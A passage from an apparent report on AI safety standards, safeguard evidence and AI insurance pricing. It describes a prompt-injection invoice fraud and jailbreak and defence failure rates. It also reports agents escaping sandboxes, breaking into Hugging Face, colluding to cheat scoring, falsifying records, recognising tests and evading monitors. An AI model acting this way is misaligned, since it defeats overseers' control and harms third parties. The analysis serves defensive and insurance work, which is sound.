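|---|---|---|
| The invoice reaches the model | Filter inputs automatically, using thresholds the company sets | Design |
| The model follows the hidden sentence | Monitor for such attacks and review the detection rules every quarter | Process |
| The model requests the payment | Allow only approved functions, check the details, and enforce rate limits and transaction caps | Design |
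| The payment goes out | Optionally, require a person to approve sensitive operations | Design |
| Someone investigates | Keep logs of what the agent did | Process |
| Every three months | Have outside experts test whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls | Process |

The transaction cap is the most promising of these for an insurer, but AIUC-1 doesn't limit how high it can be. Two auditors would agree that a company with a $5,000 cap and one with a $5 million cap both have a cap, but they could disagree about whether either cap is low enough. A person who phoned the supplier would probably discover the fraud, but AIUC describes human approval as a supplemental control, so a company can leave it out.

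A rule for agents could tie the cap to the size of a company's usual invoices, since AIUC could reasonably object that no single cap suits both a bakery and an airline. The boiler code solved a similar problem with a formula, because no single pressure suited every boiler. AIUC has already advised the Financial Stability Board that institutions should monitor the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and the time needed to detect and reverse its errors.

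AIUC-1 does not specify a result that the agent must achieve in the quarterly test of tool calls, so the test is not a performance rule. The 1897 wiring code, by contrast, set a pass mark for its cable test. In AIUC's example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund, the report records the acceptance criteria, and the institution using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

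Some requirements are even looser. AIUC-1 requires companies to "implement or document" guardrails against AI misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could argue that a written description is enough.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests on companies' agents and decides whether to certify them, while accredited outside auditors check the companies' controls. Schellman, an audit firm, says AIUC also helps applicants find gaps before the audit, and that the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside checks and warns that relying on a few testers could create "correlated false confidence".

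AIUC-1 changes quickly. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements for the January 2026 version. By July, AIUC had added one on leaked passwords and other credentials, and another on the security of code that agents write. Fast revision helps AIUC respond to new attacks, but makes it harder for insurers to learn from claims. If an insurer needs several years of claims to judge a requirement, AIUC may rewrite it before then.

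The agent itself can change even faster. Unlike a boiler inspector, who could usually assume that the plates he measured would still be there the next day, an auditor cannot assume that an agent will still use the same model. AIUC recommends that institutions reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or approval thresholds.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations rather than to individual AI systems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in 2023, and any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

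Under the standard's process rules, an organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It must then assess its risks, choose the necessary controls and compare them with a list of 38 in an annex. It can leave out controls on the list but must justify doing so. It must also hold internal audits and management reviews at intervals it plans itself.

The 38 controls are also process rules, and none mentions hidden instructions or payment limits. Those most relevant to the false invoice require the organisation to choose its own tests and the criteria for using them, monitor the system, and use it as intended. The most specific requires the organisation to decide when to record event logs, "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". Two auditors could agree on whether logs exist. The logs would help the company find out why it lost $40,000, but they would not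 stop the payment.

Two companies with identical agents could both be certified with very different safeguards if they document their reasoning and follow their plans. One might decide that any payment to an unknown account is an unacceptable risk and require a person to approve it. The other might decide that it can tolerate occasional frauds of up to $50,000 and only keep logs. Speeki, which sells compliance services, acknowledges that certification covers the organisation's process and does not mean that anyone has approved each AI system.

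Because the standard is flexible, a hospital and a bank can use the same text, and a new hazard doesn't make it obsolete. The organisation must also monitor whether its controls work and consider corrections if they don't, so a well-run company would probably tighten its controls after the first false invoice. But other companies might not hear about the fraud, because the standard doesn't require the company to share what it learned. Hartford's inspectors and the factory mutuals, by contrast, could use one customer's accident to improve the rules for everyone else.

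NIST, the US government's standards agency, asks even less of companies in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes it as a risk management process rather than a fixed set of controls.

A company following the framework would identify prompt injection as a risk, test how well its agent resists it, document the results and decide what to do. NIST doesn't certify companies that follow the framework, so auditors have no official verdict to agree on.

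NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes came from a shift in policy rather than from records of accidents.

### Rules for frontier developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models rather than the agents that companies build on them. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet their compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises developers. ComplexDiscovery reported that the office's full enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026.

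A developer that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework, evaluate its models, define how much risk is acceptable and report the results to the AI Office. These are process rules, and the developer itself sets the most important threshold, the level of acceptable risk. The chapter focuses on four large-scale risks: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A $40,000 fraud is far below that scale. The chapter also places no duties on a company that only uses a model to pay its bills.

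The code does contain one rule that sets a specific technical minimum. It calls for developers to encrypt the stored weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of unreleased models with at least 256-bit security. An auditor can check this without judging how dangerous the model is. The rule makes the weights harder to steal, but it does not affect how an AI agent carries out a task such as processing an invoice.

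Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required safeguards for models that reached them. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the loss from a false invoice would be millions of times too small to qualify.

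The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a similar approach. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. This has the form of a performance rule, but Anthropic chose the tests and judged the results, and two auditors could disagree about how much persistence a safeguard must withstand.

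Both policies mainly addressed people who deliberately misuse a model, but in the invoice attack the user is the victim. A developer may, for commercial reasons, train its models to resist hidden instructions, but neither policy set out how a company should limit its agent's payments. The developers also decide when to revise these policies, so an insurer that relied on one would depend on a rule that its own customer could change.

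### What American state laws add

Three states now require developers to publish safety frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
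|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York's legislature considered an audit requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law does not include it. The state is still building its oversight. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, and the office opened a registration portal for developers in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,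 the same as in Illinois.

AI safety laws such as Illinois's specify little about the safeguards themselves. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, required a developer to describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the measures it takes in response and its use of outside assessors. The developer had to follow its own framework, but the bill set none of the thresholds.

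The bill had stronger rules for the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor had to see the unredacted documents and report whether the developer had "substantially complied". Auditors would probably agree on whether a developer had published a revised framework within the required 30 days, but they could more easily disagree about how many broken promises amount to a substantial failure.

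The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check companies against their own standards. If one developer promises ten safety tests and completes nine, while another promises two and completes both, the auditor would report a deviation only for the first, even though it did more testing. Publishing the frameworks reduces this problem somewhat, since outsiders can see that the second developer promised less. The bill also prohibited materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

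None of the three laws would do much about the false invoice. The Illinois bill's definition of catastrophic risk included theft by false pretence if an AI system committed it without meaningful human oversight, but the incident would also have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, equivalent to 25,000 invoices of $40,000. New York's casualty threshold may be higher. Levi and colleagues give it as 100 people, although Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute as "more than fifty people".

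Incident reports could help insurers learn which safeguards fail, but insurers may never see the reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Illinois bill did the same. Illinois's emergency management agency would publish anonymised totals each year, starting by January 2029. The totals might show that incidents were becoming more common, but an insurer could not use them to match an incident to the safeguards the developer had in place.

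### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in safety-critical equipment. These requirements were due to start applying in August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

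The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they had to comply with the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, but it leaves the engineering detail largely to these standards. Europe therefore set compulsory safety goals before agreeing how to show that a system met them. Boiler owners, by contrast, received the formula and the duty to use it at the same time, so they knew at once what pressure they could run.

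European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists in a 2026 edition. The adopted standard still sets rules for processes, not technical limits. The Commission must also cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal before a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act.

Better technical standards might still not help with the false invoice. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for credit, but not paying a company's bills, so the agent would probably fall outside these requirements.

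### The closest equivalents to a plate-thickness rule

The table classifies each rule by what it specifies, and counts it as a performance rule only if the text gives both a test and a result to achieve.

| Text | Design rules | Performance rules | Process rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Several, mostly without figures | None for tool calls | Many |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None that every organisation must follow | None | Nearly all |
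| NIST framework | None | None | All, and voluntary |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | A few on protecting model weights | None, since developers define acceptable risk | Most |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks (2025) | Some, chosen by the developer | Goals without fixed tests | Many |
| State laws | None | None | Nearly all |

Many of the texts contain exact numbers, but these rarely describe a safe system. The state laws use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million to determine which developers they cover. The 72-hour figure sets how soon a company must report, and the three-month figure sets how often it must test. AIUC-1 suggests requiring approval when a system's test results change by 10 percent, but it doesn't specify what the results should be.

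The closest equivalents to a plate-thickness rule are the EU code's 256-bit encryption and some of AIUC-1's examples of good security. One AIUC-1 example is to encrypt all traffic to and from a model. Another, for agents that write software, is to use parameterised queries, which send commands to a database separately from the text that users type. If a user types a command into a form, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. Two competent inspectors could check either of these measures and reach the same verdict.

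Parameterised queries solve a problem similar to the false invoice, but only for databases. An ordinary language model reads its instructions and the invoice as a single sequence of text, so a rule-writer can't simply require a company to separate them inside the model. A payment limit avoids this problem because the payment software enforces it however the model interprets the invoice. If AIUC added a formula for the highest permitted limit and required a person to confirm every new bank account, two auditors could reach the same verdict on the false invoice.

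## How well AI safeguards have been shown to work

Training a model to refuse suspicious payments helps only if the model behaves in use as it did in tests, whereas a payment limit does not depend on the model's behaviour. There are engineering reasons to expect measures borrowed from ordinary computer security, such as access limits, to work. The evidence for safeguards that depend on a model's behaviour comes almost entirely from tests, and the results have often not held against new attackers or in new settings.

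For most products, even test results are scarce. The Cambridge-led AI Agent Index examined what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model. Most of the useful measurements come from a few large developers and the researchers who test their models.

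### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding it for answering ordinary sample requests helpfully and refusing dangerous ones. The resulting tendency to respond this way is spread across billions of numbers, with no single part that an inspector could measure, so developers test it by sending the model requests and counting the failures.

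*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured how well refusal training held up on its own. Of 10,000 AI-written prompts designed to get past the refusals of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 percent succeeded. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so the failure rate in everyday use would be far lower, but an insurer covering deliberate misuse should give refusal training little credit.

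Training can also make an agent behave less safely. OpenAI examined the training of a model that later took part in a break-in at another company, and found that the model tried to reach systems outside its assigned task more often as training went on. Some of these attempts helped the model complete its tasks, and training rewarded it for them.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is usually a separate model, called a classifier, that scores each request before the main model answers or each answer before the user sees it. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

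When Sharma and colleagues added filters to the same model, the failure rate on the 10,000 prompts fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters refused an extra 0.38 percent of real users' requests and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. This is a good controlled test because the researchers changed only the safeguard and used enough prompts that chance had little effect on the result.

But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, 16 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps triggering the filter. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the filtered model, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within about a week.

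Outside testing can improve filters without measuring how often they fail. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards, it sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI used to improve its classifiers and monitoring. The number of reports doesn't show how many weaknesses remain, just as Hartford's counts of boiler defects didn't show how many defects were left.

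### Defences against hidden instructions

Some defences against prompt injection train the model to ignore instructions in documents, and others use a filter to find them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and harmful requests. Their developers had reported failure rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

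This difference could cause an insurer large losses. Suppose a customer receives 10 false invoices a year, each for $40,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year if a defence fails 1 percent of the time, and $360,000 if it fails 90 percent of the time. Real attackers may be less skilled than these researchers, so the true figure could lie anywhere between these amounts.

Another approach keeps instructions and documents apart outside the model. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. With the false invoice, it would work as follows:

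1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps for paying the bill.
2. A second model reads the invoice and fills in details such as the amount, but cannot make tool calls.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which details came from the invoice.
4. Before any payment, the software checks those details against the company's rules.

The hidden sentence could not add a step to the program. It could still supply a false account number, but a rule allowing payments only to accounts already on file would block the transfer. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, agents using CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for agents without it. In exchange for this loss of usefulness, the company gets a guarantee limited to what its written rules cover.

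The AI Agent Index found published prompt-injection weaknesses for only two of its 30 agents. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the other 28 probably have undisclosed weaknesses.

### Limits on an agent's permissions

Security engineers try to give each person or program only the access needed for its job, a principle called least privilege. For an AI agent, this can mean read-only access to the accounts, a list of approved suppliers or a payment cap. These limits apply no matter why the agent fails. For example, a $1,000 cap stops a $40,000 payment whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a misread decimal point or a badly trained model.

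The field evidence is indirect. Marsh McLennan's favourable result for limits on administrator rights was about people's access rather than agents'.

Companies also loosen these limits as agents improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If the chance of failure fell by 80% while the possible damage grew tenfold, the expected loss would double.

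In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) argues that underwriters should ask what authority a company has given its agent and make the answer a main factor in the price. The same model might pose a modest risk when it drafts letters and a much larger one when it controls payments. Zhu notes that safety evaluations can show insurers how losses might arise, but they are not a record of actual losses.

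### Human approval of actions

Banks have long required a second person to approve large transfers. An AI agent can similarly wait for a person's approval before taking a risky action. This protects the company only if that person notices when something is wrong.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. But the habit of clicking yes makes it easier to miss the rare dangerous request. A company could test for this by mixing a few fake attacks in with the real requests and counting how many its staff approve, much as many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails.

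Anthropic and OpenAI have both built models that review risky actions in place of a person, or before one sees them. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI ran its reviewer over records from the July 2026 break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. A reviewing model makes approval less tiring for people, but the safeguard then depends on how another model behaves.

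### Isolation and the Hugging Face break-in

Developers use a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They often switch off other safeguards during these tests to see what the model can do, so the isolation has to work.

AI safeguards have failed through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the real internet. The company's first search, covering about 141,000 records of the model's work, missed a set of records that contained the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million records found no other cases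 as serious.

The most serious known failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They accessed parts of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

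OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and some did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

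Faulty tasks contributed to the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, these 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to look for a way out of its sandbox.

At Brockton, a careful inspector had no way to find the crack that destroyed the boiler. OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

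| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing a shared service, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
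| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it |

The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and did not examine the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the researchers said the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

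The next table compares the evidence for the six safeguards.

| Safeguard | Theory of why it works | Controlled tests | Field record | Evidence on rare, severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Weak | Good, with high failure rates under attack | Incidents, but no fair comparison | Very little |
| Filters | Moderate | Good, with large reductions | Little public data | Very little |
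| Training or filters against hidden instructions | Weak | Good, with high failure rates under adapted attacks | Little public data | Very little |
| Limits on permissions, including systems like CaMeL | Strong | Some | Indirect, from cyber claims | Caps bound the loss if they hold |
| Human approval | Moderate | Some, mainly of automated reviewers | Little public data | Very little |
| Isolation | Strong, if the barrier holds | Attack tests by developers | Several known escapes | One severe case studied in depth |

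### The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI announced its first new rules in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company required stronger sandboxes, paused some training for two weeks, and expanded its monitoring, in which automated systems examine what a model does and the reasoning it writes down. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

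A research model escaped again on 20 September, 33 days after that announcement. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the escape within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) attributes the delay to a failed kill switch. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

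The rules OpenAI published in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, are more precise. Researchers now train frontier models with no live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. The company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out, as a test of the barriers. A control system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* must halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and output also halts if the control system fails.

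These are unusually good examples of codified practices for AI. The ban on live internet access is a design rule, which an inspector could check by examining the network. The 35-second limit is a performance rule, which two inspectors with a stopwatch could test and agree on. The limit would have mattered in September, when staff wanted to stop the work and couldn't do so quickly, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the on-call team saw no need to stop.

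The rules also cover a stage of AI development that few insured companies take part in. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. After release, when customers connect the model to their email and bank accounts, it relies more on the model's training, on filters and on investigating misuse afterward. So an insurer covering a bakery's payment agent would learn little from how well OpenAI isolates models during training.

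### What would validate the containment rules

OpenAI's main evidence so far is that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what that incident looked like. A better test would use incidents that the people who built the monitoring had never seen.

Attack tests can provide some evidence of how well safeguards work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to attack the environment's new barriers. The agents found ways to escape the virtual machines that confined them, reach the internet, and cross between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI could then fix these weaknesses, but an insurer would also want to know how many the agents had missed. Testers could estimate this by planting known weaknesses and counting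 how many the agents found. They could also remove one layer of isolation at a time, in a safe replica, to measure how much protection each layer adds.

Researchers also need to test the explanation of what went wrong. If impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, far fewer agents should try to escape when none of the tasks are impossible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access outside researchers would need for such work, including permission to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

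A field record will take longer. OpenAI's agents are known to have reached the internet without permission in late May, on 8 July and on 20 September, or about once every two months. If escapes continued at that rate and happened at random, the chance of seeing none in *t* months would be e^(−*t*/2):

| Time without an escape | Chance of this if the rules had no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 61% |
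| 3 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 5% |

OpenAI would need to go about six months without an escape before luck became an unlikely explanation for the absence of escapes. Even then, the result would be convincing only if the company could be sure it would notice an escape. In July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after the victim had disclosed it publicly.

The Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers who studied the break-in think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, even six months without another such incident would support the rules only for models about as capable as those OpenAI had been training.

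### Why a good result may not carry over

Developers replace their models within months. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. An insurer that had given a premium credit for GPT-6 Astra's honesty would have had to reconsider it within weeks.

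A single model can also behave very differently in different settings. After the break-in, OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product normally uses. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. This is good news for that product, but it also means a company could undo most of the benefit by changing the instructions.

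Models show this inconsistency even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and slightly changed questions. The share of questions they could get wrong was therefore several times larger than the share they missed on a single try.

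Attackers make it harder to show that an AI safeguard works, because they look for whatever a test has missed. In July the attackers were the AI agents themselves. OpenAI blocked their first route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and they had found another by 8 July. Boiler corrosion, by contrast, does not adapt to inspections, so a rule that catches it this year will probably catch it next year.

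Some models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. According to OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers have made their models safer or just trained them to do well on safety tests. The break-in gives some reason for this worry, because the agents tried to falsify records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on, so the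 practical effect may have been small.

Finally, nobody can calculate how close an AI safeguard is to failing. The boiler formula gives a bursting pressure, but no similar calculation shows how much more capable a model must become before it can escape a sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured arguments for the safety of each large training run, but acknowledges that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes as models grow larger among the limitations of its analysis.

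### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

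METR would have expected a fairly low risk even if Anthropic's safeguards were weak, so an insurer shouldn't give a credit for those safeguards based on METR's conclusion that the risk is low. Similarly, a boiler may be safe because its fire is too small to raise much steam, but that doesn't show that its plates are strong or that it would be safe with a bigger fire.

The risks from AI show signs of growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

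The misalignment review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They say Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their criticism is more credible because the company could have blocked it, but a deeper investigation might have found stronger evidence for or against the safeguards.

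### What cheap testing can settle

AI safeguards are easier to compare experimentally than boiler designs were. A tester can run the same agent thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and change nothing else, whereas nobody could burst thousands of identical boilers to compare two kinds of joint.

A tester could detect a fall in an agent's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.7 percent with about 29,400 runs. At 10 cents a run, the comparison would cost about $2,900 and could finish in days, whereas a cyber insurer might need years of claims to detect the same change. The tester could also assign the safeguard to runs at random, so the result would not be distorted if careful owners were more likely to use it.

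Quick testing also weakens the objection that models change too quickly. If a test takes only days, a company can repeat it whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. OpenAI already replays records of its staff's coding work to see how a new model behaves before staff start using it. Unlike boiler inspectors, who had to wait for cracks to grow, AI testers can look for a known weakness before a new version goes into use.

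Testers can realistically validate some safeguards against common, well-understood losses. For a payment agent, they could send thousands of false invoices, vary the attacks, and measure how often money reached an account that was not on file. They would still need claims or incident reports to learn how often criminals attempt such frauds and how much each one costs, because a safeguard that halves the success rate of attacks saves an insurer little if attacks are rare.

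Testing is less useful for failures like the Hugging Face break-in. Running one agent 29,400 times in isolation would not have shown what 1,200 agents did once they could exchange messages. Testers would have had to suspect beforehand that the agents might cooperate, and then run many of them together for days. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study that one incident afterward.

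## What AI insurers check and price today

An insurer can cover an AI system without knowing which safeguards work, as long as it can measure how often the system makes mistakes. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done this since 2018 under the name aiSure. Other insurers rely on certification, tests of the system or questions about how a company manages its AI. No insurer appears to have published a premium discount for a specific AI safeguard. Some general insurers are moving to exclude AI from their coverage altogether.

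### How aiSure covers an error rate

The aiSure approach suits systems that make many similar predictions, which someone can later mark as right or wrong. Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, sells this cover with Munich Re for losses of up to €15 million. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of what an AI company might promise its customers, such as catching 98 percent of fraudulent transactions or valuing homes within 10 percent of the sale price.

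Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Mosaic's account of its policies describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. The applicant supplies the model's past predictions and the actual outcomes.
2. Munich Re examines how the applicant built the model and how it updates and monitors it, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data.
3. It uses the past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium.
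4. The insurer writes the agreed threshold into the policy.
5. The parties compare new predictions with outcomes, and the insurer pays if the model misses the threshold.

The customer can be a company that sells an AI system with a guarantee or one that uses AI in its own work. The threshold for a payout can also be based on human performance. In Munich Re's example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI, the insurer pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

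### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a camera system that finds defective metal parts and guarantees that it will miss no more than 5 percent of them. A factory using the system produces 10,000 defective parts a year, so the guarantee allows 500 misses. The insurer pays $2,000 for each miss beyond that.

In a test on 2,000 parts known to be defective, the system misses 80, or 4 percent. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.1 and 4.9 percent. Chance also affects how many parts the system misses during the year, which adds an uncertainty of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000), or 0.20 points. The combined uncertainty is √(0.44² + 0.20²), or 0.48 points.

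The threshold is 1 point above the measured rate, a gap of about 2.1 times the combined uncertainty. If the errors follow a bell curve, the insurer has about a 2 percent chance of paying, and its average payment is about $650 a year. The next table shows how the size of the test changes these figures when the measured rate stays at 4 percent.

| Defective parts in the test | Likely range of the true miss rate | Chance of a payment | Average payment per year |
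|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.3–6.7% | 24% | $39,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.1–4.9% | 2% | $650 |
| 20,000 | 3.7–4.3% | Under 0.01% | Under $1 |

A seller with only 200 test results would therefore pay much more for cover than one with 2,000, even though both systems did equally well. This gives sellers a reason to collect better evidence.

The calculation assumes that next year's parts resemble those in the test. A presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The inputs can change, for example if the factory buys shinier metal that the camera misreads. The right answers can also change, for example if customers start rejecting parts with small scratches.

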